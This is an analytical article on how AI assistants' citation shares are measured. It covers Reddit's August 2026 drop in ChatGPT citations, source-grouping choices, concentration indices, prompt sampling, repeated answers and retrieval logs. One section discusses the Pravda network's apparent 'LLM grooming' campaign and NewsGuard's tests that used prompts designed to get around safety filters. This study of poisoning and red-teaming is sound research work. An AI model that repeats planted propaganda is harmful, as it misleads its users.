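Wikipedia is a useful test of the num=100 theory, because it usually ranks near the top of Google's results and so should have been unaffected by the change. G2 says it was unaffected, and that Wikipedia's visibility in Profound's data rose as Reddit's fell. But Semrush found that Wikipedia's share fell too, from about 55% of ChatGPT responses to less than 20%. If Semrush is right, the theory is at best incomplete. OpenAI didn't confirm either explanation.

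### The drop of August 2026

Reddit's citation share in ChatGPT recovered and then fell again. In Promptwatch's data, it averaged 3.83% from July 18 to August 7, 2026, and 0.52% from August 14 to 17, a fall of 86.4%. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* describes two separate drops, from the high 3s to the mid 2s on August 8 and then to below 1% on August 14.

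97th Floor's *ChatGPT's Reddit Citations Just Fell 86%. Here's Why You Shouldn't Panic* (2026) lists three baselines, 3.83% from Promptwatch, 16.7% from Ahrefs and 4.5% from Gizmodo, as evidence that nobody agrees. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Gizmodo's number is also from Promptwatch, and is the highest level rather than the average. If the Ahrefs number is a share of answers, it is compatible with 3.83% of citations as long as answers average at least 4.4 citations, and those in cloro's sample averaged 13.2.

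cloro's data also makes it possible to separate lost links from a growing denominator.

| ChatGPT answers with sources, 2026 | Sources per answer | Reddit links per answer | Reddit's citation share | Answers citing Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 8 | 13.2 | 0.43 | 3.28% | 26.7% |
| August 8–13 | 24.9 | 0.19 | 0.78% | 13.3% |
| From August 14 | 22.8 | 0.05 | 0.20% | 3.4% |

cloro calls the first step a demotion and not dilution. It was really both. Reddit's citation share fell by a factor of 4.2, because ChatGPT gave it fewer than half as many links while nearly doubling the links in each answer. The second step was almost entirely a loss of links.

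Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) compares two weekly snapshots in ten industries and gives separate ChatGPT figures for three of them. In those three industries, Reddit's ChatGPT citations fell from 1,408 to 270, and its share fell from 1.94% to 0.21%, while ChatGPT's total citations rose by 64.5%. Even if Reddit had kept all 1,408 citations, its share would have dropped to about 1.2%.

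ChatGPT's model and its search behavior both changed on August 8. cloro found that GPT-5.5 produced every answer in its sample on August 7 and that GPT-5.6 took over the next day. According to Search Engine Journal, the share of ChatGPT's queries that used the "site:" operator, which restricts a search to one website, jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%. Suganthan Mohanadasan explains in *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* why this could hurt Reddit. If ChatGPT looks for running shoes only on the Runner's World site, a Reddit thread can't appear in the results.

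Neither change explains the drop on August 14, when the model stayed the same and the use of "site:" was steady. Some people blamed Reddit's decision in July to require logins on an older version of its site, but that probably isn't the cause, because a general barrier to crawlers should have affected other assistants too, and Reddit's share of Perplexity's answers rose slightly. Promptwatch warned that its own data collection could be at fault, which now looks unlikely because cloro and Brandlight found the drop separately. In cloro's data, Reddit was still in only 4.9% of ChatGPT answers in early October. The cause of the larger drop remains unknown.

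The drop also prompted claims about which sites had benefited. *Reddit lost 86% of its ChatGPT citations. Here's who actually took them* (2026) says YouTube and Wikipedia collected Reddit's "vacated share". Because shares have to add up to 100%, Reddit's fall from 3.83% to 0.52% would by itself raise every other site's share by about 3.4%, from 5% to 5.2%, for example. Only a count of links can show whether a site gained more.

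Reddit told Axios that the drop had "no meaningful impact" on its business, because AI assistants send it little traffic. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported a record 21% fall in its share price on August 3, before ChatGPT's citations changed, and attributed it to the lack of new licensing agreements. The shares fell even further, by 29%, on October 30 after slower sales growth and a weak forecast, according to Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%* (2026).

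### What counts as one source

The numerator also depends on how the auditor groups the cited links. Each link leads to a single page, which sits on a host. The host is the full server name in the page's web address, and it may begin with a prefix such as "blog" or "shop". Several hosts can share a registrable domain, the part of the name that an owner registers. A publisher may own several domains, and an auditor may also group publishers into types, such as news sites or shops.

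Suppose 25 of the seed company's 45 links go to its main host and 20 to its blog. The company also owns a gardening magazine on another domain, which has 15 links. All the gardening shops in the sample together have 105 links, counting everything they own.

| Unit | Citations | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's most-cited page | 6 | 2% |
| Its main host | 25 | 8.3% |
| Its registrable domain | 45 | 15% |
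| Everything it publishes | 60 | 20% |
| All gardening shops | 105 | 35% |

Similarweb's list of ChatGPT's source domains ranks Amazon fourteenth and Amazon's image server, which has its own domain, tenth. Combining the two would put Amazon fourth, ahead of Walmart.

Żatuchin is unusually open about such decisions in an audit of links in AI answers about brands. The main dataset has 131,514 links from answers in 12 languages. Of these, 23,027 point to a Google forwarding address that hides the real destination. If those links were counted unchanged, that address would be the most-cited source, with four times as many links as Wikipedia. Żatuchin replaced the address with the site name in each link's title field but did not check the replacements by hand.

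Grouping hosts into registrable domains reduced the number of sources from 23,399 to 21,033. It also combined Wikipedia's language editions, and Wikipedia then led in 11 of the 12 languages. In Lithuanian, a business newspaper's domain led with 4.4% of links, but that domain also includes a separate service on its own host. Researchers studying journalism would want to count the newspaper and the service separately.

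Grouping by type is less reliable, because someone has to decide what type each site is. In Żatuchin's data, the automatic labels identified one of Gemini's 23,032 links as a company website. After a correction to identify the sites behind forwarding addresses, the number was 1,477. Without the correction, an auditor might have concluded that Gemini almost never cites companies' own sites.

An earlier version of the audit also reported that 85.7% of links went to sites the brands did not own. It identified brand-owned sites by looking for the brand's name or a known alias in the domain, which can miss a subsidiary with a different name and wrongly include an unrelated site that uses the brand's name. The published data didn't include the list of aliases, so Żatuchin couldn't reproduce the figure and withdrew it. In the new version, 82.4% of links went to sites outside a "brand-associated"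 category, which can include dealers as well as the company itself. This figure is close to the old one but doesn't confirm it, because the new category doesn't measure ownership.

Pooling links from several assistants implicitly weights each assistant by the number of links it supplied. Perplexity supplied 69% of the links in the main dataset, so the overall results mostly describe Perplexity. Wikipedia receives 4.4% of all links, but 3.9% if Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's system are weighted equally.

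### Measuring concentration

One way to measure whether AI answers draw on many sites or just a few is to count how many sites account for a given share of citations. Żatuchin found that 18.4% of domains received 80% of citations. Counted by host instead of domain, the figure was 21%. These percentages also depend on sample size, since a larger sample usually picks up more sites that appear only once or twice.

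The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, puts the whole distribution into one number:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the numbers of citations to sites i and j, n is the number of sites, and μ is the mean number of citations per site. The sum runs over all pairs of sites, counting each pair in both orders. G is 0 if every site has the same number of citations and is close to 1 if one site out of very many has them all.

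The difficulty is deciding which sites to include. If ten sites get 30 links each, G is 0. If the audit also includes ten similar sites that the assistant never cited, G rises to 0.5, though the answers are the same. An audit that lists only cited sites will therefore find less inequality than one that lists every site the assistant could have cited.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use, avoids this problem. It is the sum of the squared citation shares, so sites with no citations add nothing. Ten equally cited sites score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, with or without the ten uncited ones. But the score still depends on whether the auditor counts sites or publishers. If two of the ten sites belong to one publisher, counting publishers raises the score to 0.12.

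### Can a fixed panel still show a trend?

The companies that sell these figures can reasonably argue that even if their questions are unrepresentative, asking the same ones every week shows what changes. cloro tells readers to treat its levels as rough and the changes as the finding. *Share of Voice in AI Search* (2026), a page on a technical reference site, strongly criticises vendors' percentages because nobody has a list of all the answers AI systems give. Each vendor therefore reports a share of a sample it chose, and one vendor's figures can't be converted into another's. The page makes an exception for Microsoft, which can count every citation it displays for a grounding query. It also accepts that a vendor's share can be a useful internal diagnostic if the prompts stay fixed.

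Evidence from August 2026 offers some support for the defence. Three companies used different prompts and measured different starting levels, but all found that Reddit had lost most of its share of ChatGPT's citations.

| Company | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptwatch | 3.83% | 0.52% | 86% |
| cloro | 3.28% | 0.20% | 94% |
| Brandlight | 1.94% | 0.21% | 89% |

The periods don't match exactly, since Brandlight's first snapshot is dated August 9, a day after the first step. Still, agreement this close would be a strange coincidence if nothing had happened. In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says Promptwatch's reports seem to give credible hints of otherwise invisible changes to AI products, though he notes that they cover only the prompts it tracks.

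Citation percentages are comparable over time only if the panel stays the same, including the prompts, the number of times each one runs, the assistants and the rules for counting links. Vendors often change these as they grow. *Share of Voice in AI Search* notes that one Semrush index went from 2,500 prompts to 126 million between versions, so a trend line across the two would mostly reflect the new prompts.

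Small changes are also hard to interpret. As a control, Brandlight put the same questions to a frozen version of one system, which product updates could not affect. That version's total citations still fell by 3.3% in a week. A 90% fall is far larger than that, but the 4% fall in Google AI Mode's citations that week could be noise.

A trend in one panel may not hold for other questions, either. Across all the assistants Brandlight tracked, Reddit's citations fell by 13% that week in answers about consumer goods and by 81% in answers about personal insurance. A tracking company would therefore have reported a much larger fall if most of its customers were insurers than if most were consumer brands.

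## Which questions were asked, and how many times

Every citation percentage describes the answers to a particular set of questions. Suppose an assistant cites a retailer's site in 30% of its answers about shopping and 5% of its other answers. If 80% of a tracking company's questions are about shopping, the company will find the site cited in 25% of answers. If only 10% are, it will find the site cited in 7.5%, even though the assistant's behavior is the same.

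The overall rate is a weighted average:

p = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here wₖ is the share of questions of type k, and pₖ is the share of answers to those questions that cite the site. If 80% of the questions are about shopping, the sum is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If 10% are, it is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%.

Pollsters have the same problem when too many pensioners answer a survey. They reweight the answers to match the age distribution in a census. There is no census of the questions people ask AI assistants. The companies have records, but nobody outside them can list the questions. Without the weights, an auditor can say only that the retailer's true rate is between 5% and 30%. A reliable breakdown by topic would narrow that range, but reweighting would still assume that the panel's shopping questions resemble those of real shoppers, and it couldn't account for topics the panel leaves out.

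The mix of questions even affects whether an assistant searches. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 prompts from real conversations with AI systems, collected by Aiso, which measures brands' visibility in AI answers. ChatGPT searched for 18 of the 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. At those rates, ChatGPT would search for 63% of the prompts in a panel that was 80% commercial, but only 11% in a panel that was 10% commercial. The sample is small and Tannenbaum does not present it as typical of ChatGPT use, but the gap is large.

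### Where the questions come from

A sampling frame is the list from which a study draws its sample. Marketing companies often start with search keywords, as Semrush did for its 2025 chart, and turn them into prompts. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, also started with keywords, collecting about 13,100 that were trending on Google or X in the United States between July 16 and August 10, 2025. They entered them into Google and saved about 40,500 related questions that it suggested. Another 2,281 questions came from a collection of controversial topics on the question-and-answer site Quora.

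The result was 55,936 queries, 96% of which began with topics trending that summer. Arts and entertainment made up 27% of them and sports 17%. People ask how to get rid of weeds every year, but the subject rarely trends, so a set of queries built this way will contain little about it.

Researchers can also write the questions themselves. This works well for testing how assistants handle something specific, such as a known false claim, but the resulting percentage applies only to the questions the researchers wrote.

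Other researchers use questions from volunteers. Search Arena is a public website where people put a question to two AI search systems and can vote for the better answer. Its published dataset has 24,069 conversations with 11,650 users in 136 countries, from March to May 2025. These users had chosen to visit a website for comparing AI models, and AI was one of the main topics they asked about. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked for questions about the environment in the English part of the dataset and found only questions about the weather.

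A browsing panel comes closer to ordinary use. Its members install software that records the pages they visit, so researchers can see searches that weren't made for a study. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used March 2025 records from 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches. Of these searches, 18% produced an AI summary. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources Pew recorded in the summaries.

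Pew did not record the summaries its panellists had seen. Between April 7 and 17, a scraping service repeated every search and saved at most three source links from each summary. Since 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources, the 15% could have been different if Pew had counted every link. The panellists may also be unusual, because according to Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, the study began with 1,254 people who had answered a survey in 2023 and lost some who left the panel, did not agree to share their browsing data or were inactive that month.

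In the Pew study, Google produced a summary for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. Two panels on the same topics could therefore get very different numbers of AI answers just because one used keywords and the other used full sentences.

### Three academic audits

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) used the whole Search Arena dataset to study news citations. Yang extracted 366,087 citations from the answers of 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and compared the cited domains with a long list of news sites. News sites received 9% of the citations. The top 20 outlets accounted for 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Reuters had 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations. Yang describes these as shares of all citations, but they can't be, because news sites would then have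 received at least 28.5% of citations overall.

Yang also measured how similarly the models cited news sites, on a scale from 0 (no outlets in common) to 1 (citations divided among outlets in the same proportions). Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. Pooling the three companies therefore raises the same weighting problem as in Żatuchin's audit.

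Allaham and Diakopoulos extracted 11,185 different English questions from Search Arena, of which 1,325 were about politics or health. They kept the 432 that were relevant to the United States, dropping questions such as "Why is Taiwan a country?" They took another 280 questions, about the environment, from the users of a climate chatbot, who were mostly in France. They asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity each of the 712 questions once.

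The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of the citations, and 59.1% of domains were cited only once. The audit mainly looked for pages written by AI, and a detection program flagged 16% of the 19,154 pages whose text the researchers could extract. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because the program missed about a third of the articles in a test set from sites known for publishing AI-written text.

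Environmental questions make up 39% of this sample because the researchers chose to include that many. They account for 54% of the pages ChatGPT cited, because it cited an average of 20 pages per environmental question and fewer than 10 per political question. Any statistic based on cited pages gives extra weight to the questions whose answers cite the most pages.

Zhang and colleagues compared six AI systems with ordinary Google and Bing results for the same queries. Of all the domains found, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% in both AI answers and search results. At one point they describe the 37% as a share of the domains in AI answers, but the AI-only domains make up about half of those, or 37 ÷ (37 + 38).

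Some of the gap comes from the study's design, so it doesn't necessarily show that assistants draw on a part of the web that search engines miss. The researchers recorded only the first page of search results, so a site on Google's second page counted as absent. They also compared six assistants with only two search engines, and counted each domain once, so an obscure blog with a single citation had the same weight as Wikipedia. The finding doesn't imply that half of the links in AI answers lead to sites a Google user wouldn't see.

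Yang used questions from volunteers and found that OpenAI's models cited Reuters and the Associated Press far more than any other news outlets. Zhang and colleagues used questions based on trending topics and found that ChatGPT favoured the same two agencies more than Google or Bing did. Because the two sets of questions were so different, the preference probably comes from OpenAI's systems rather than from the questions.

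### The Pravda dispute

In 2025, two groups of researchers tested whether chatbots were spreading Russian propaganda and reached very different conclusions. Both studied the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers. Some researchers suspect that it is aimed at AI systems, which might be trained on the articles or find them when searching. They call this tactic "LLM grooming".

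NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked about each claim in three ways. One prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one imitated a user trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48%, and gave no useful response in the rest.

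A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a paper in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, eight times each, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

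Some of the gap comes from the counting rules. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Another twenty answers in their study linked to Pravda sites and described the claim as unverified or as a matter of conflicting reports. Counting those twenty would raise their rate from 5% to about 10%. That is still far below 34%, so the prompts and the choice of chatbots probably matter too.

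The two studies are much closer on citations. NewsGuard found links to the network in 56 of its 450 answers, or 12%, and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 34 of 416, or 8%. Two of NewsGuard's ten chatbots never cite sources, and without them its rate would be 16%.

The 8% is an average over three types of question. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the Harvard study, gives the number of links for each question.

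| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| NewsGuard's claims | Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | Are there NATO military facilities in Odesa? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The researchers could have reported anything from 0% to 12.5% by using only one type of question, depending on which type they chose. The choice of chatbot mattered even more. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers, Grok gave six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none.

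Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked four chatbots another set of questions, about the war in Ukraine, in five languages and collected 300 answers. The study was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% of answers to demands for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view. But only two links in the whole sample went to the Pravda network. Most of the questions were about broad subjects, such as refugees and peace talks, that many other outlets cover.

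Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if grooming had worked, links to Pravda would turn up across all kinds of questions, but they found them only for narrow ones. This argument is weakened by the fact that a network that floods the web with articles on obscure claims would produce the same pattern, because it has no competition on those claims. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one does, since the network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind and doesn't seem to look for gaps. Their results are better evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects.

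NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The disagreement is about how much the problem matters. NewsGuard says its three styles of prompt reflect how people use chatbots for news, and someone who has just seen a false claim on social media may well ask about it in a leading way. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a chatbot is likely to cite these sites only when a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and that few people will do so under normal conditions.

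Neither side has data on how often people ask such questions. If one question in 10,000 concerned a claim like those NewsGuard tested, and 12% of the answers to those questions linked to Pravda, the network would appear in about one answer in 80,000. If one question in 100 did, it would appear in about one answer in 800. The difference between 8% and 12% is small compared with that uncertainty.

Later results don't settle whether chatbots have improved. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reported in December that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Russian influence operations 20% of the time. That is lower than the earlier 34%, but NewsGuard used 30 new prompts and was promoting its own data as the remedy.

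### The same question, asked again

An assistant's answers vary from run to run, so a single run may not be typical. In the Harvard study, two runs of the same question differed in whether the chatbot supported the false claim 17% of the time for Gemini and 3–4% of the time for the other three chatbots. Copilot and Grok were just as consistent in whether they linked to Pravda.

Low averages like these can hide a question whose answers vary widely between runs. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight runs of three questions, in four runs of another, and in none of the runs of the other nine. For the question with links in four runs, 16 of the 28 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 57%. Averaged over all 13 questions, the disagreement rate is only about 4%. Someone who asked that question once would have had an even chance of concluding that Copilot never cites Pravda on the subject.

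Location and language can also change the sources. Alyukov and colleagues ran half of their tests from Manchester and half from Bern, and Gemini supported false claims at the same rate in both. Maristany de las Casas tested each language through servers in countries where people speak it, and found state-linked sources in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. Differences that small could easily be chance. But both studies used questions about international politics, and location probably matters much more for questions about restaurants.

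Auditors usually try to remove personalisation. Zhang and colleagues used private browsing windows and turned off ChatGPT's memory, and Maristany de las Casas opened new accounts. This makes the systems easier to compare, but the results describe what a user would see with no saved memories to shape the searches.

How an auditor accesses the system also matters. Collecting answers through a company's developer interface is cheaper than collecting them through its consumer app. Allaham and Diakopoulos used the consumer versions because earlier research had found that the two give different responses. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of the Search Arena answers that Strauss and colleagues studied, but only 38% of the answers that Zhang and colleagues collected from Gemini's own website a few months later had no sources. The questions and model versions also differed, so the interface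 may explain only part of that gap.

Settings can change the result even in the consumer app. Allaham and Diakopoulos switched on web search in ChatGPT before asking their questions, as did Zhang and colleagues. If many people leave the choice of whether to search to the model, these studies' figures, like Promptwatch's, would overstate how often people see links.

### How much repeated answers add

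Suppose a company asks 100 questions ten times each and reports a result based on 1,000 answers. If the assistant cites the same sites every time, the last nine runs add nothing, and the company really has 100 observations. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers to each question. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two answers to the same question are than answers to different questions. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if answers to the same question always match. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. Dividing 1,000 answers by 8.2 gives an effective sample of about 122, and the margin of error is √8.2, or about 2.9, times as wide as the usual formula gives.

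In the Harvard study, all 34 answers with Pravda links came from five of the 52 combinations of a question and a chatbot. Each combination had eight answers. From the published counts, ρ is about 0.87 and the design effect about 7.1, so the 416 answers carry roughly as much information as 58 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of Pravda links is about 5% to 11% if all 416 answers are treated as independent, and about 1% to 15% after allowing for the repeats. NewsGuard's 12% is inside the wider range, so the two studies' citation rates may not differ. Their rates of repeating false claims do differ, because the upper limit on the Harvard study's 5% rate would be only about 11% even if all eight answers in every combination had matched.

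An auditor who can collect 1,000 answers and wants an overall rate should therefore ask 1,000 different questions once each. Repeating a question is useful for other purposes, such as estimating how likely it is to produce a particular source. In another part of Tannenbaum's study, ChatGPT answered 16 questions ten times each, and four of the questions never produced a citation. A single run could not have shown whether those four consistently produced no citations or just happened to produce none that time.

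Links also cluster within answers. An answer that cites one Reddit thread is more likely to cite another, so Yang's 366,087 citations, spread over about 65,000 answers, provide less information than the same number of independent observations would. Random error is still tiny in a sample that large. The bigger risk is the wrong mix of questions, which more data can't fix. In the panel with 80% shopping questions, the retailer's figure would still be 25% after a million answers.

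### Sources that never appear

Suppose a medical charity's site does not appear in any of ChatGPT's answers to the 712 questions from Allaham and Diakopoulos. The charity might conclude that ChatGPT never cites it. But if ChatGPT cited the site in a proportion p of answers, the chance of missing it in n independent answers would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of missing it satisfies:

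(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 712 answers the limit is 3/712, or about 0.4%. ChatGPT could cite the charity in as many as 42,000 of ten million answers to similar questions, and the audit could still miss them.

The limit applies only to questions like those in the sample, so it can't rule out frequent citations in answers about other topics, such as how to donate to charity. Repeating questions also raises the limit. Alyukov and colleagues found no Pravda links in 96 answers about widely debunked claims. If the answers were independent, the rule of three would limit the rate to about 3%. But they came from asking four chatbots the same three questions eight times each. If repeating a question never changed whether a chatbot linked to Pravda, there would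 be only 12 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as 22%.

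## Logs of what a system searched, opened and cited

A site that never appears among an assistant's links may still turn up in its searches. To check, an auditor needs a retrieval log. A complete log would record, for each answer, the queries the assistant sent, the results the search engine returned, the pages the assistant opened, the passages that went into its context window, and the links the user saw.

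The difference between receiving a search result and opening the page matters in a copyright suit against OpenAI by the New York Times and other publishers, who allege that ChatGPT's browsing service copied their articles. According to OpenAI's court brief, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), in over 96% of the alleged instances of copying, OpenAI received only a short snippet from Microsoft's Bing search engine and never requested the article.

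Outsiders can see some parts of the log. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes a "sources" list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. The list doesn't include the passages that went into the context window. The log also distinguishes between searching the web, opening a page and searching within a page, though it sometimes omits the queries.

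Researchers can study the consumer version of ChatGPT by recording the data its website sends to the browser, which includes search results the user never sees. They can also ask users to donate their chat histories, which people in Europe have a legal right to obtain.

### Visited and cited pages in 2025

The Search Arena answers that Strauss and colleagues studied came with search logs, so they could compare the pages in each log with the pages the answer cited. For each of 13,929 answers from 11 models, they calculated:

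attribution gap = pages in the search log − pages cited

The gap is the number of distinct pages in the log that the answer doesn't cite. Citations to pages outside the log don't count. If the log lists ten pages and the answer cites four of them, the gap is six.

| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
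| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

The gap was zero in 39% of answers, which Strauss and colleagues describe as perfect attribution. Two fifths of those answers, or 15.6% of all answers, had a gap of zero because their logs were empty.

For a standard current-affairs question with five search results and an answer of typical length, Strauss and colleagues estimated a gap of 0.18 pages for GPT-4o, 3.04 for Gemini and 3.12 for Sonar. Sonar's estimate is below its median gap of five pages, probably because five results is half its usual number. When two models answered the same question, each extra page in a model's log was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 more citations, depending on the model. Models from the same company differed more than the companies did, so Strauss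 and colleagues attribute the gaps to design choices rather than technical limits.

The paper calls the gap "ecosystem exploitation" and assumes that the model read every page in its log. That is a strong assumption if a log can include pages for which the model received only a snippet. The gap is better understood as the number of pages the model had available but did not cite, whether or not it used them.

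### Why GPT-4o's logs matched its citations

Strauss and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trimmed GPT-4o's logs to the pages the model cited. That would explain its median gap of zero, which makes OpenAI look like the most generous of the three companies in crediting sources. In a few tests on ChatGPT's own website, they saw the model visit far more pages than it cited. They also took the 7% of GPT-4o's citations that were missing from its logs as a sign of trimming.

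OpenAI's documentation supports their suspicion. The GPT-4o models in the study have almost the same names as the search models in OpenAI's older developer interface, which always search before they answer. If Search Arena used those models, the empty logs in 24% of answers can't mean that GPT-4o didn't search. The documentation for that interface describes only two parts of a response, the text and a list of cited addresses. Anyone who treated that list as a search log would get the impression that GPT-4o cited almost everything it visited.

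Donated chat histories provide a better comparison. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In these records, GPT-4o cited 17.5% of the pages its searches returned. At that rate, an answer with two citations would have had about 11 search results.

Even in the fuller donated histories, 7.3% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from the search results, almost the same share as in 2025. The missing citations are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI trimmed the logs.

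Gemini's 92% may partly reflect how Search Arena handled citations. Google's developer interface supplies them as records separate from the answer's text, and Strauss and colleagues counted only links in the text. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) collected answers from a newer Gemini model through Google's interface between June and September 2026. Only 15.6% of those answers had no citations, and the average answer cited ten pages.

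### Retrieval and citation in 2026

Amani and colleagues' records cover several years and many models, but they come from people's ordinary use of the assistants.

| Assistant | Replies with a search | Search results per searched reply | Pages cited per searched reply | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.1% | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 2.6% | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 5.6% | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
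| DeepSeek | 4.8% | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

Grok's 1.8% may reflect gaps in the records more than Grok's behavior. When the researchers queried a newer Grok model through its developer interface, it cited 25.5% of its search results. The model may have changed, or the chat histories may leave out many of the links that users saw.

An assistant that cites a low share of its search results doesn't necessarily give little credit. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data behind ChatGPT's answers to questions from Search Arena between March and July 2026. On average, GPT-5.5 in its faster "Instant" mode received 23 main search results and cited 6.5 pages. GPT-5.4 in its slower "Thinking" mode, tested on fewer questions, received 74 and cited 7.8. Dividing citations by results makes Thinking mode look far worse, although it cited more pages. Both citation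 counts include supporting pages that ChatGPT may not show separately.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could use OpenAI's developer interface as a substitute for ChatGPT itself. They ran 80 questions 20 times each in both, and collected up to five pages of Google results for each question. For GPT-5.5, the developer interface and Google results together contained 26% of the pages that ChatGPT cited, and 49% of the hosts. A log from the developer interface is therefore weak evidence about which pages ChatGPT's users see.

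Even so, such a log can help explain why a page gets few citations. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about home internet service 13 times to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, through the developer interface. It consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its results, but only 3.5% of those in positions 11 to 20. Among pages on the same website, how often and how high a page appeared in these searches explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT citations over the previous 90 days. Features of the page itself, such as its title and length, explained 2.8%. A publisher who knew only the citation counts might rewrite a page when the problem was that the search rarely found it.

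None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI's documentation now recommends for web search. Strauss and colleagues proposed a more lasting solution, a standard log that gives every page a fixed identifier and a relevance score. Outsiders could then list the pages a system retrieved and check whether it cited the most relevant ones. OpenAI's "sources" list includes page addresses but no relevance scores.

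### Answers without a search

Assistants differ widely in how often they search. Amani and colleagues put the same 1,000 questions to four models through their developer interfaces. GPT-5.3 ran a search for 14% of the questions, DeepSeek for 58%, Grok for 77% and Claude for 83%.

Part of the difference comes from the standing instructions that companies give their models. OpenAI's o4-mini ran searches on 634 of the 1,000 questions with its own search instructions, and on 478 when the researchers gave it GPT-5.3's leaked instructions. A company can therefore reduce many sites' answer shares at once by editing these instructions.

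If an assistant shows links only after a search, a site's answer share is the product of three rates:

answer share = s × d × c

Here s is the share of answers with a search, d is the share of those that display links, and c is the share of answers with links that also cite the site. Citation share leaves out s and d because an answer without links adds nothing to the site's citations or to total citations.

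For example, an assistant might search the web to answer 80 of 100 gardening questions in March and 40 of them in April. Each answer that uses search has five links, and in both months a quarter of those answers link once to a university's gardening service.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a search | 80 | 40 |
| Total links | 400 | 200 |
| Answers citing the service | 20 | 10 |
| Service's citation share | 5% | 5% |
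| Share of answers with links | 25% | 25% |
| Share of all answers | 20% | 10% |

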